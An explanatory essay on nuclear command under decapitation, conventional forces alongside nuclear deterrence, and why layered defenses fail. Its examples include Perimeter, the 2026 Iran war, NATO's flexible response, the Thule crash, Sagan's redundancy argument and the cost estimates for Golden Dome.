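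Soviet leaders rejected predelegation because they wanted to keep control at the center. Instead they built Perimeter, which Blair describes as a "dead hand" that automated retaliation. Other accounts put a duty crew in a deep bunker, with authority to launch if leaders had switched the system on, sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command was lost. (Some writers now want to give a similar job to AI.)

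A leader who trusts such a system has less reason to fire on a doubtful alarm, because he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies. An enemy also gains less by killing him, but Perimeter could have done little to deter such an attack because the Soviet Union kept it secret. Blair described it in the *New York Times* in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

### Always and never

A nuclear command system must ensure that weapons always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, which officers call positive control, and that they never work otherwise, which officers call negative control. Protections against decapitation mostly strengthen positive control, but they somewhat weaken negative control.

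| Remedy | What it protects | Where it fails | Added risk of unwanted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened bunker | Leaders and staff, for weeks | Accurate or very large warheads | Small, unless leaders distrust the bunker and fire on warning |
| Airborne post | Leaders or a general, for hours | On the runway, or when fuel runs out | An officer may act for a president who is alive but out of contact |
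| Line of succession | Lawful authority | Successors die together or cannot prove who they are | Two people may both believe they are in charge |
| Advance authority | The ability to retaliate without Washington | A commander misreads the situation | More people can start a nuclear war |

The trade worsens as a government delegates to more people. Suppose, for illustration, that each commander with advance authority has a 30 percent chance of surviving an attack and being able to act, and a 0.1 percent chance each year of using that authority by mistake. Suppose also that these chances are independent.

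| Commanders with authority | Chance that at least one can retaliate | Yearly chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 97% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 2.0% |

Predelegating authority to 20 commanders instead of 10 adds less than three percentage points to the chance of retaliation but doubles the risk of a mistake. So even a government that accepts predelegation should probably limit it to a few people.

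Safeguards against misuse can make retaliation less reliable. The American military requires two people for every task involving nuclear weapons, and many weapons stay locked until a higher command sends a code. Each safeguard is a layer that might stop an unauthorized launch, but it is also one more step that has to work when the military is ordered to retaliate.

Designers can reduce this conflict by letting a safeguard expire. According to Blair, a single Minuteman crew of two can vote to launch, and its vote takes effect after at least 30 minutes unless another crew in the squadron vetoes it. Any other living crew can therefore stop a rogue one, but if the other four crews are dead, the vote launches all 50 missiles.

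Safeguards on launch orders also depend on how much time crews have. In the 1990s, Blair writes, Pentagon investigators found that hackers could take over a radio transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately obey an unexpected order. Submarine crews could wait because an enemy could not find them, but Minuteman missiles might be destroyed during a delay, so the Air Force did not make the same change.

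Blair wanted to apply this reasoning to the whole force. He thought the weakness of command pushed both superpowers toward launching on warning and even striking first while their leaders were still alive. His 1985 book recommended near-term repairs so that the command system would survive a first strike and allow prompt retaliation. In the long term, he wanted to delay any retaliation by at least 24 hours. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) still made a similar case, calling for the United States to give up launching on warning and build a command system that could endure an attack.

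Spending on durable command can therefore help with both jobs, unlike spending on predelegation. But a 24-hour delay demands much more of the system than a quick launch does. Aircraft would have to refuel at surviving airfields, and leaders would have to stay in contact with forces for a day after losing most of their normal communications. If planners adopted the delay without paying for that endurance, they would make decapitation more attractive to an attacker.

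### Iran in 2026

The war in Iran gives recent evidence on what happens when an enemy kills a country's commanders. On 28 February 2026, the first day of their air campaign, the United States and Israel killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, the defense minister, the army chief of staff and the head of the Revolutionary Guards, according to The National's *Iran’s 'mosaic defence'* (2026).

In the 2000s Iran's Revolutionary Guards prepared for a loss of contact with Tehran by reorganizing into 31 provincial commands, each able to fight on its own. Iran also predelegated authority to use conventional weapons. On 1 March the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that military units were acting on "general instructions" given in advance.

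Iran kept launching missiles and drones across the region for days, and about three weeks into the war Ynet's *‘Decapitation illusion’* reported that launches had recently increased, although each barrage was fairly small. Israeli officials told Ynet that Iranian command was shaken but not broken. But Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said it was in "utter chaos", according to Hindustan Times' *After Ali Khamenei, Larijani killings, is IRGC calling the shots in Iran?*. The small size of the barrages does not show which account is right, because the bombing was destroying missiles and launchers as well as killing commanders.

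Decentralization may also have made Iranian fire harder to control. RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* reports that Turkey intercepted an Iranian missile on 4 March and that Azerbaijan accused Iran of launching drones at an airport the next day. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both. Analysts thought poor coordination could help explain strikes on hotels and shopping malls in the Gulf, though some may have been deliberate.

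Khamenei's son Mojtaba formally succeeded him, but three weeks into the war Mojtaba had not appeared in public, and outsiders doubted that he was in control. In July, *Chaos in Iran's chain-of-command, questions swirl over who really controls Tehran* (Hilotin, 2026) still described diplomatic and military moves that conflicted with each other. In August, Mojtaba made six military appointments in 48 hours to fill gaps in the command structure, according to *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War* (Sharifi).

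Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its experience applies only partly to nuclear command. But it is good evidence that forces that already have weapons and instructions can retaliate even after their leaders are killed. An attacker planning to kill a nuclear power's leaders would have to take that seriously, particularly if it did not know what authority that country's commanders held.

But Iran's commanders had an easier task than American commanders would have in a nuclear war. They could fire conventional missiles without a coded release from the capital, and they could try again the next day if a barrage failed. The bombing also left much of Iran's infrastructure standing. A single nuclear explosion several hundred kilometers up could send an electromagnetic pulse across the whole United States, and explosions in the atmosphere could black out long-distance radio. American missile crews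 might then be alive and willing to retaliate but never receive a valid order.

Mistakes with nuclear weapons are also more dangerous. A stray conventional missile over Turkey caused a diplomatic dispute, but a nuclear one could have started another war. Iran's looser control was a reasonable risk for a country already under attack. It would be a much worse risk for a nuclear state in peacetime, when a mistake is more likely than an attack.

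Iran's confusion in July also points to the problem of how to stop a war, which predelegation does little to solve. Ashton Carter asked who would be left to help end a nuclear war if the United States had killed the Soviet leadership. A surviving leader who wanted a ceasefire would need to reach every commander who held advance authority, over the same damaged links that had made predelegation necessary.

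## Conventional forces beside the nuclear deterrent

A country can have nuclear forces that survive any attack, and commanders able to use them, and still lose territory a piece at a time. Suppose that in the late 1960s Soviet troops had seized one West German town, stopped there and offered to negotiate. The American president could have ordered a nuclear attack, but the Soviet Union would probably have answered it, and tens of millions of people would have died in each country. He could also have accepted the loss of the town. If Soviet leaders expected him to do that, his missiles would not have deterred them from seizing it. The credibility problem is that a threat to answer a small attack with nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would do the defender far more harm than the attack itself.

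Conventional forces (troops, ships and aircraft that fight without nuclear weapons) give a president an alternative to a nuclear response. They are also expensive. More than 90 percent of planned American defense spending goes to things other than nuclear forces, and conventional forces account for much of that. President Eisenhower tried to save money on them in 1953, but eight years later the Kennedy administration thought the saving had become dangerous.

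### The New Look

Eisenhower's New Look policy relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation so that the country could spend less on other military forces. The National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy* (1953) sought to meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the American economy, which the council thought was already in substantial danger. Tax rates were close to their Second World War peak, yet the government had run a deficit of $9.4 billion in fiscal 1953 and expected another of $3.8 billion in 1954. Tax cuts already written into law would reduce revenue by up to $8 billion a year.

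The council expected the rivalry to last for decades. It argued that more borrowing would bring inflation and higher taxes would discourage work and investment, so either could slow the growth needed to pay for defense later. In effect, Eisenhower's advisers weighed future growth against current military spending. Although the Soviet Union was devoting about a sixth of its national product to its military, the advisers wanted adequate strength "at the lowest feasible cost".

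Conventional defense of Western Europe seemed to offer too little for its cost, since the National Security Council judged that even with the German troops then planned, the allies would lose a considerable part of the region to a full-scale attack. The main deterrent was American willingness to use nuclear weapons, and allies would have to supply most of the ground forces for local wars. If fighting began, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions", a policy the council kept secret. *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, a later Eisenhower policy (reproduced in Wellerstein, 2020), explicitly included the use of nuclear weapons in military operations short of general war, if the president authorized it.

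The council also warned that the New Look would weaken once both countries had plenty of nuclear weapons, because the threat of general war then "becomes less available as a sanction against local aggression". That had not fully happened by early 1961, but the Soviet arsenal was growing, and an army takes years to build.

### Flexible response

Critics such as General Maxwell Taylor argued in the 1950s that the United States needed more choices than nuclear war or surrender. Kennedy's administration agreed, and its policy of meeting an attack at whatever level the enemy chose became known as flexible response. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the alliance that defended Western Europe, did not adopt it until December 1967. NATO attributes the delay partly to Kennedy's assassination and the Vietnam War.

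NATO's *Final Decision on MC 14/3* (1968) describes much the same danger as the seized town. If the alliance could not handle every kind of aggression, the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact might make a limited attack "under the umbrella of Soviet strategic nuclear capability", win quickly and call for talks. The alliance prepared three responses:

- Direct defense would defeat the attack at the level the enemy had chosen, so that the enemy had to give up or take the risk of escalating.
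- Deliberate escalation would raise the stakes in steps. NATO might open another front, explode a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, or strike selected military targets.
- General nuclear response meant massive strikes on nuclear forces, other military targets and, if required, cities.

NATO did not want an attacker to know which response to expect.

The budget argument for flexible response began with the diminishing returns on nuclear weapons. Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's Systems Analysis office, calls this the "flat-of-the-curve" argument in American Heritage's *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*. Another dollar might therefore do more good if spent on conventional forces, but only if they had a reasonable chance of stopping the Soviet army, and most officials believed they did not.

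### Counting divisions

The belief came largely from counting divisions, which are large army units. Planners credited the Soviet Union with about 175 divisions and the United States with 16. Enthoven later told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that his analysts could not make sense of this, because the Soviet army had only about twice as many soldiers.

| | Soviet army | US Army | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
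| Divisions | 175 | 16 | 11 to 1 |
| Soldiers | 2 million | 1 million | 2 to 1 |
| Soldiers per division | 11,400 | 62,500 | 1 to 5.5 |

(The last row divides the whole army by its divisions, so it includes people in schools, depots and headquarters.)

The US Army said it needed 30,000 soldiers in peacetime, and 45,000 in wartime, to maintain a division in Europe with its supporting artillery and engineers. Soviet divisions were considerably less than half as large, but according to Time's *Too Little McNamara?*, the Army had counted them one for one against American divisions, ignoring the American advantage in firepower and support.

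Enthoven's office counted soldiers, guns and tanks instead. Over the 1960s, as intelligence agencies gathered better data, the office concluded that NATO and the Warsaw Pact had about the same number of soldiers in central Europe. Worldwide, NATO had as many military personnel as the Pact or slightly more.

This changed how much another division seemed to be worth. A government that thinks it has 16 divisions against 175 gains little from a 17th, which the enemy would overrun with the others. If the two sides are roughly equal, one more division might prevent a defeat. Enthoven thought NATO could match the Soviet Union's conventional forces with a fairly modest increase in spending, if it also closed unneeded bases and canceled ineffective programs. He cited General Bernard Rogers, NATO's commander in the 1980s, who had suggested an increase of about 4 percent. Enthoven did not say whether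 this meant a single increase or one every year, which would compound to almost 50 percent over ten years.

Enthoven's account also shows that exaggerating a threat does not always lead to more spending. The Pentagon had overstated the Soviet threat to nuclear forces while asking for new weapons. But Enthoven argued that overstating the Soviet army's strength discouraged spending on conventional forces, because it persuaded people that conventional defense was hopeless.

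Enthoven was defending his own work, and equal totals don't guarantee a successful defense. Suppose each side has 30 divisions and the defender puts five in each of six sectors. The attacker can hold the rest of the front with 15 divisions and send the other 15 into one sector, where it will outnumber the defender three to one until reserves arrive.

Many divisions on both sides were also understrength. The National Academies later counted only those nearly ready to fight, and found about 50 in the Warsaw Pact and 36 in NATO. Ten of the 36 were French, and seven of those were in France. The National Academies considered the balance closer than these numbers suggest, but the numbers are less encouraging than Enthoven's.

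Surprise could make the balance worse. Roger Facer, a former senior British defense official, warned in a report described by Military Strategy Magazine that weak conventional forces might invite a quick strike with a limited objective. NATO feared that the Warsaw Pact could prepare a full-scale attack in 15 days or less, with much of the preparation going unnoticed, and that cautious politicians would delay NATO's own mobilization.

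Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why NATO Needs a Conventional Defense* reports that the allies did not provide enough divisions, fighter squadrons or supplies for the strategy, and that NATO went on relying on nuclear weapons almost as heavily as before because this was cheaper. Although flexible response was the official strategy, the allies still followed much of Eisenhower's reasoning in their budgets.

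### Why European allies objected

Cost was only part of the reason. Many European officials also feared that strong conventional forces would weaken the American nuclear guarantee. If the United States could fight a long war in Europe without using nuclear weapons, Soviet leaders might hope to invade without risking their own cities. For Europeans, a long conventional war would itself be a catastrophe, so they wanted any attack to carry an obvious risk of nuclear war.

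A simple model shows what the two sides disagreed about. Suppose the attacker values seizing a town at 1 and would lose 200 in a nuclear war. Its expected gain is the chance that the seizure succeeds minus 200 times the chance that it leads to nuclear war. The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out losses in the conventional fighting.

| NATO's position | Chance the seizure succeeds | Chance of nuclear war | Attacker's expected gain |
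|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear threat only, fairly credible | 100% | 1% | −1.0 |
| Nuclear threat only, less credible | 100% | 0.3% | +0.4 |
| Conventional forces added, same nuclear risk | 40% | 0.3% | −0.2 |
| Conventional forces added, lower nuclear risk | 40% | 0.1% | +0.2 |

In the American argument, which compares the second row with the third, the nuclear threat has become too weak to deter the attack, and an army makes up for that weakness. Europeans feared the fourth row, in which the attacker takes the army as a sign that NATO will not use nuclear weapons. Counting soldiers and tanks could not show how the Soviet leadership would interpret them. *The NATO Central Region and the Balance of Uncertainty*, a 1983 article, gives the European position some support by arguing that even weak NATO nuclear forces could cause damage and uncertainty beyond the war-fighting capabilities of either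 alliance.

Britain's ammunition policy fits this view of the war. Denis Healey, the British defense secretary, told Enthoven that the British army in Germany needed only three days' supply because the war would be over in three days. Enthoven replied that the war would certainly end that soon if the army had only three days' ammunition, and he wanted enough for at least three months.

West Germany also objected to giving up its own land. When the German army gave up ground to exhaust its attackers in 1917, the ground was in France and Belgium. NATO's front line ran along West Germany's eastern border, so a defense in depth of that kind would have meant fighting across West German towns, and the West German government would not accept a plan that gave them up. NATO therefore committed itself to "forward defence", with troops stationed as close to the border as was necessary and possible.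 Some would stand behind others in "appropriate echeloning in depth". Both requirements remained in NATO's *MC 48/3*, which dealt with carrying out the strategy.

The result was politically necessary but expensive, because defenders who are not allowed to retreat must be strong along the whole front from the first day. Luttwak thought the same expense had led Rome to pull back from its frontiers.

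### Does nuclear stalemate cause smaller wars?

Some scholars think that a secure nuclear stalemate even makes small attacks more likely, because each side can start a limited fight without much fear that it will turn nuclear. This idea is called the stability–instability paradox and is usually credited to the political scientist Glenn Snyder. If it is right, each improvement in second-strike forces increases the need for conventional forces.

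Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, analyzed statistics on pairs of states and found support for the hypothesis. The odds of war fell steeply when both states had nuclear weapons, but he concluded that the weapons also encouraged conflict at lower levels. Bell and Miller, in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, instead found that pairs of nuclear states were neither more nor less belligerent than other pairs in low-level disputes. They also doubted earlier results that made nuclear pairs 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. An estimate that extreme probably means the data contain too few wars between nuclear states to support it.

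These comparisons don't quite test the paradox, which concerns how stable a nuclear balance is rather than whether two states have the weapons. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, compared pairs of nuclear-armed states with one another. Moving from an unstable balance to a stable one was associated with a 950 percent increase in the probability of a militarized dispute, which includes threats and shows of force as well as fighting. If an unstable pair had a 2 percent chance of a dispute each year, a stable pair would have a 21 percent chance. Bell and Miller could still be right about the average, since frequent disputes between stable pairs might offset rare ones between unstable pairs. But few pairs of nuclear-armed states have ever existed, so a handful of rivalries can decide the result.

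*No paradox here?* (2021) examined three rivalries before and after nuclear weapons entered them: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. The researchers used other pairs of states to estimate how much conflict each rivalry would have had without the weapons, and found only limited support for the paradox. In *Ignore the Paradox*, a later E-IR article about Ukraine, the same researchers called the evidence for it "very flimsy". Cohen argues that the paradox does explain conflict in South Asia, but that the danger fades with time. He suggests that Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, may have moderated his foreign policy after a ten-month military crisis with India in 2002.

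More recently, Park argues in *Nuclear Opportunism* that the conflicts of 2025 illustrate the paradox, because Russia and Israel used the protection of nuclear deterrence to pursue territory and prestige. But Ukraine and Israel's opponents have no nuclear weapons, so these wars are weak evidence about what happens between two nuclear states. They are better evidence that a nuclear power can fight a large conventional war while its arsenal discourages others from joining in.

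The statistics don't prove the paradox, but the case for conventional forces doesn't depend on it. A country needs some way to respond to small attacks even if nuclear weapons don't make them more likely.

### Covering different threats

Suppose a country's nuclear forces deter 99 percent of possible nuclear attacks but only 20 percent of attempts to seize a border town. More nuclear missiles would hardly raise the second figure. An army that defeats 80 percent of the remaining attempts would cut the share that succeeds from 80 percent to 16 percent, but it could not stop the missiles in the 1 percent of nuclear attacks that are not deterred.

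NATO planned to use nuclear weapons if its armies were losing, so those weapons were a second layer of defense against a major invasion. The armies could not back up nuclear deterrence in the same way if it failed. Conventional forces are worth funding mainly because they can respond to attacks that nuclear forces cannot credibly answer. This is a sound reason to spread money across both, but it differs from the usual argument for defense in depth, in which one defense backs up another against the same attack.

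The same argument applies to allies and diplomacy. Allies supplied the bases and ground troops that the United States could not provide alone. Diplomacy could settle disputes and hold the alliance together against Soviet attempts to divide it, which missiles and tanks could not prevent.

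## How layered defenses fail

NATO's nuclear weapons could back up its armies because few events would have disabled both. Many other defenses have layers that are more likely to fail together. Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the chance that all of them fail only if they fail independently and the threat doesn't change in response to the defenses. An earthquake meets the second condition, but an enemy may not, because it can look for the weakest point.

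### Shared causes

A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that disables several defenses at once. Suppose each layer fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, three layers all fail together 0.1 percent of the time. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that strikes every layer at once. That cause alone defeats the whole defense 1 percent of the time. At other times each layer fails about 9.1 percent of the time, which adds very little:

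0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.011

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

With shared failures, three layers fail together about 11 times as often as the simple formula predicts. A fourth layer barely helps, and no number of layers can bring the overall failure rate below 1 percent. Halving the shared failures would cut the rate to 0.6 percent with only three layers, so additional money should probably go toward finding out what the layers have in common.

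It is hard to foresee every way that layers of defense can fail together. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes several aviation and space failures that engineers had considered practically impossible. In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. In 1989 an engine exploded on a DC-10, and the shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems, although each had its own pumps and differently designed sources of power. In 1996 the guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down because its software had produced a number too large to handle, and the identical backup did the same within milliseconds.

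Downer objects to the reliability figures that engineers derive from backups, not to the backups themselves. US regulators require safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Nobody can test a part for that long, so engineers assume that redundant parts fail independently and multiply their failure rates. Backups also need sensors and switches to control when they are used, and some of those have no backup of their own.

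Safeguards that seem independent can fail together if they share a component. On 24 November 1961, according to a chronology published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado cut every link from the Strategic Air Command's headquarters to NORAD and to the three radar stations that watched for missiles. The links were supposed to follow independent routes, but all of them ran through that station. Officers, unaware of this, thought the cause was either an enemy attack or an extraordinary coincidence, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers ruled out an attack by radioing a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland, whose crew contacted the radar station there and found it intact.

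### The Thule crash

A B-52 on the same kind of mission later showed how a backup can create a new danger. During the 1960s the Strategic Air Command always kept up to 12 nuclear-armed bombers in the air, in case a surprise attack destroyed the rest on the ground. The Nuclear Information Project's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* explains that another armed bomber circled above Thule to watch the radar station. If the station went silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked.

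In 1966 McNamara proposed ending the airborne alert, which would have saved $123 million a year. Missiles had made the flights less necessary, and the radar network was fully working by then. The Strategic Air Command and the Joint Chiefs objected, and the two sides compromised on four bombers a day. One of them still went to Thule, and the command did not tell civilian officials about that assignment.

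On 21 January 1968 a pilot on the Thule flight put foam cushions over a heating vent before takeoff. Some hours later the cabin was cold, so he opened a valve to draw in hot air from the engines, and within about half an hour the cushions were burning. The crew emptied the fire extinguishers, lost electrical power and could not read their instruments through the smoke. Six of the seven men ejected and survived. The co-pilot, who had given up his ejection seat to rest, died trying to bail out through a hatch.

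The bomber, with no crew aboard, flew over the base, turned, and crashed on sea ice about 7.5 miles away. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium across the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. About 700 American and Danish specialists spent nine months on the cleanup.

NORAD had three ways to learn whether Thule was safe: a direct radio link, a relay through a bomber flying nearby, and an alarm that would show red if it detected a nuclear flash. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation points out that one accident could have made all three look like evidence of war. If the bomber's 1968 crash had set off a nuclear explosion near the base, both radio links would have gone dead and the alarm would have shown red. Officers would have been unlikely to suspect an accident, because the map of alert flights that the president had approved showed none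 near Thule.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, also considered what would have happened if the bomber had hit the radar without a nuclear explosion. Both radio links would still have gone dead, but the alarm would have detected nothing. A surprise attack with conventional weapons would have looked the same.

Neither happened. It is hard to say how likely a nuclear explosion was, but the military could not guarantee that the bombs were safe in a crash. A plane near Thule had been useful in 1961, but the mission required only a crew and a radio, and the mistake was to send hydrogen bombs on it. The day after the crash, Strategic Air Command ordered nuclear weapons off its airborne alert planes, and in 1969 it was still running the Thule flights without them.

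### More guards, less security?

Sagan told the Thule story in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which tested two theories of accidents against the record of American nuclear forces. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that serious accidents are bound to happen occasionally in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and that leave little time to correct mistakes. Other researchers thought good organizations could prevent them. Sagan found the record fitted Perrow's theory better.

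He returned to the subject after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, when experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he gave three reasons why this might backfire:

- An added guard might be working for the terrorists. If each guard has a 1 percent chance of being a traitor, a force of five has a 5 percent chance of containing at least one, and a force of 20 has an 18 percent chance.
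- Guards may pay less attention because they expect colleagues to notice a problem.
- Managers who feel safer may take greater risks. In 1986, for example, the company that built the space shuttle's boosters supported launching *Challenger* in cold weather partly because it expected a second rubber seal to hold if the first did not.

Sagan illustrated the second problem with a lone guard who is 75 percent effective. Each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, until a force of six is worthless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on this assumption. If each addition instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95, a larger force does much better:

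| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers the multiplying versions more plausible because people experienced in guarding such sites use large forces. He adds that guards who expect to win are less likely to run away, and that a bigger force can make sure nobody does a critical job alone. One traitor among 20 guards also matters much less than one among five. But no public data show which curve is right. Bunn suggested collecting some from exercises in which mock attackers raid nuclear plants. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

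Sagan's argument is a good reason to examine each backup before adding it. It does not show that backups usually make things worse, and Sagan did not advise against hiring guards.

### The reply from reliable organizations

The theory Sagan rejected came from studying organizations that do dangerous work with very few accidents. A 1991 paper by Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, summarized in Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, drew on fieldwork in American air traffic control, on nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and at a California electric utility with a nuclear plant. All three were far more reliable than organization theory predicted.

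*High reliability organizations* (2019) lists backups, in the form of multiple, independent channels of communication and decision-making, among the features of such organizations. Others include constant training, learning from near misses, and giving authority to the people closest to a danger. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor who sees something wrong can stop flight operations. Constant training of this kind discourages the shirking that worried Sagan by teaching people that checking one another is part of their job.

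It is less clear whether nuclear forces can learn in the same way. A carrier crew lands planes every day and soon discovers its mistakes. Warning officers get plenty of practice at dismissing harmless signals, but none has ever had to recognize a real nuclear attack. In a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, however, Sagan wrote that the military had performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected".

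Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) fault both schools for blurring the difference between reliability and safety. The Ariane rocket illustrates the difference. Both of its computers shut down as designed, which caused the rocket to break up, and a third identical computer would not have helped.

### An attacker who chooses

Bunn observes that security is harder to design than safety because intelligent attackers, unlike hazards such as volcanic ash that can damage airliner engines, look for badly protected targets and may think of a method that the designers did not.

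The economist Jack Hirshleifer described two extreme cases in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). In a weakest-link defense, the worst part determines how safe everyone is. His example was an island protected by dikes, where the sea comes in over the lowest one. In a best-shot defense, only the best part matters, as when several batteries fire at a single incoming missile and one hit is enough.

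Suppose a country has three defenses with strengths of 2, 5 and 9. If an attacker can choose which one to face, the country's protection is 2, and more money helps only if it goes to the weakest defense. If the attacker must defeat all three, protection is at least 9, and improving the weakest may be a waste. Planners who call both arrangements "layers" could easily spend money on the wrong defense.

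In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007), the political scientist Robert Powell showed that when an attacker can see the defenses and pick a target, the defender should divide its budget to make the attacker's best option as poor as possible.

Take a city worth 100 and a military base worth 40. An attack on an undefended target always succeeds, and each unit of money lowers the chance of success there by 10 percentage points. The first six units should all go to the city, because until then it is the more attractive target:

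100 × 0.4 = 40 × 1

After that, the defender should divide the money so that the two targets stay equally attractive to an attacker. With 13 units, the city gets eight and the base gets five. The table compares this division with the best one against a random danger, such as a storm, that is equally likely to strike either place.

| Division of 13 units | Expected loss from a random danger | Expected loss from an attacker who chooses |
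|---|---|---|
| 10 to the city, 3 to the base | 14 | 28 |
| 8 to the city, 5 to the base | 20 | 20 |

The first division follows the equal-return rule and is better against storms, since a unit spent on the city always prevents more damage than one spent on the base. But it makes the city completely safe and leaves the base an easy target for an attacker. The equal-return rule still works if planners account for how the attacker would respond. The 1964 damage-limitation study did this by matching antiaircraft missiles to missile defenses at each city.

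Powell's approach also shows which places to leave undefended. In this example, a radio mast worth 15 should get no defenses, because an attacker expects to gain 20 from either of the other targets.

Some measures, such as intelligence that catches attackers on the way, protect every target at once. If such a measure stops a fifth of all attacks, it cuts the loss from 20 to 16. Achieving the same reduction by defending the two sites individually would cost 1.4 units. With ten such bases instead of one, it would cost 10.4 units. A general defense therefore becomes better value as the number of targets grows.

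### What the Maginot Line did

The Maginot Line is the usual example of a strong defense that an attacker went around. France built this system of forts along its border with Germany in the 1930s. It had fewer young men than Germany and wanted a small force to hold the border while the rest of the army mobilized. The planners expected the forts to divert a German attack north into Belgium, where French mobile divisions would meet it.

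The line largely did that job. In May 1940 Germany attacked through the Low Countries, and the best French and British divisions moved into Belgium as planned. But seven German armored divisions went through the Ardennes, a hilly forest just beyond the northern end of the main forts. French commanders had expected any attack there to be slow enough for reserves to arrive. The Germans crossed the river Meuse on 13 May and reached the English Channel a week later. They captured some smaller forts, but most of the large ones were still holding out when France signed an armistice in June.

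The forts of the Maginot Line held up fairly well in 1940, and the worst failure was in the mobile defense meant to meet an attack elsewhere. France had sent the army that formed its main reserve toward the Netherlands, leaving little behind the Ardennes. Historians disagree about whether it also left too many divisions behind the forts. A defense that diverts an attack is still useful if the country has kept enough money and troops for the place where the attack will go.

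### Three layers against a hundred warheads

A missile defense can try to stop an attack at three stages: while the rocket motors are burning, while the warheads coast through space, and as they come down. Suppose that each stage stops 70 percent of what reaches it, and that the stages fail independently. The share of warheads that gets through all three is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

Stopping 97.3 percent of warheads would be an impressive technical achievement. But the chance that none arrives falls quickly as the attack grows:

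| Warheads fired | Expected to arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 76% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 6% |
| 1,500 | 40 | Almost zero |

For an even chance of stopping all 100, each layer would have to stop about 81 percent, and for a 90 percent chance, about 90 percent.

The layers are also likely to share sensors, computers and communications. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from something that disables the whole system, 97 percent of the time about two of the 100 warheads arrive, and the other 3 percent of the time all 100 do. The average of about five would give a government a poor idea of the risk.

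Layering reduces the number of interceptors a defense needs. If three layers each fire one interceptor at every warhead that reaches them, and each lets 30% through, the defense uses an average of 1 + 0.3 + 0.09, or 1.39, interceptors per warhead. A single layer that had to fire three at once would use more than twice as many. But if each warhead travels with nine decoys that the sensors cannot tell apart from it, the defender needs about 14 interceptors per warhead.

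Decoys are also the best technical argument for having different layers. A missile does not release its decoys while its motor is still burning. Light decoys work well in space, where they fly like heavy warheads, but air slows them down near the end of the flight. An attacker therefore needs more than one countermeasure to fool all three layers, or could use cruise missiles, which fly low and avoid the defenses in space.

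### Golden Dome

The United States is now planning a layered defense on a much larger scale. President Trump ordered work on it in January 2025 and later named it Golden Dome. The Washington Examiner's *Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) describes a system on the ground, in the air and in space that would protect the whole country, including Alaska and Hawaii, against ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles. (Hypersonic missiles maneuver at more than five times the speed of sound.)

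Trump put the cost of Golden Dome at $175 billion in May 2025, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). The program's director, General Michael Guetlein, raised the estimate to $185 billion in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at $1.2 trillion in May 2026.

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump, May 2025 | $175 billion | The whole system |
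| Congressional Budget Office, 2025 | Up to $542 billion | Space-based parts only, over 20 years |
| General Guetlein, March 2026 | $185 billion | Deployment over 10 years |
| Congressional Budget Office, May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | Development and operation over 20 years |

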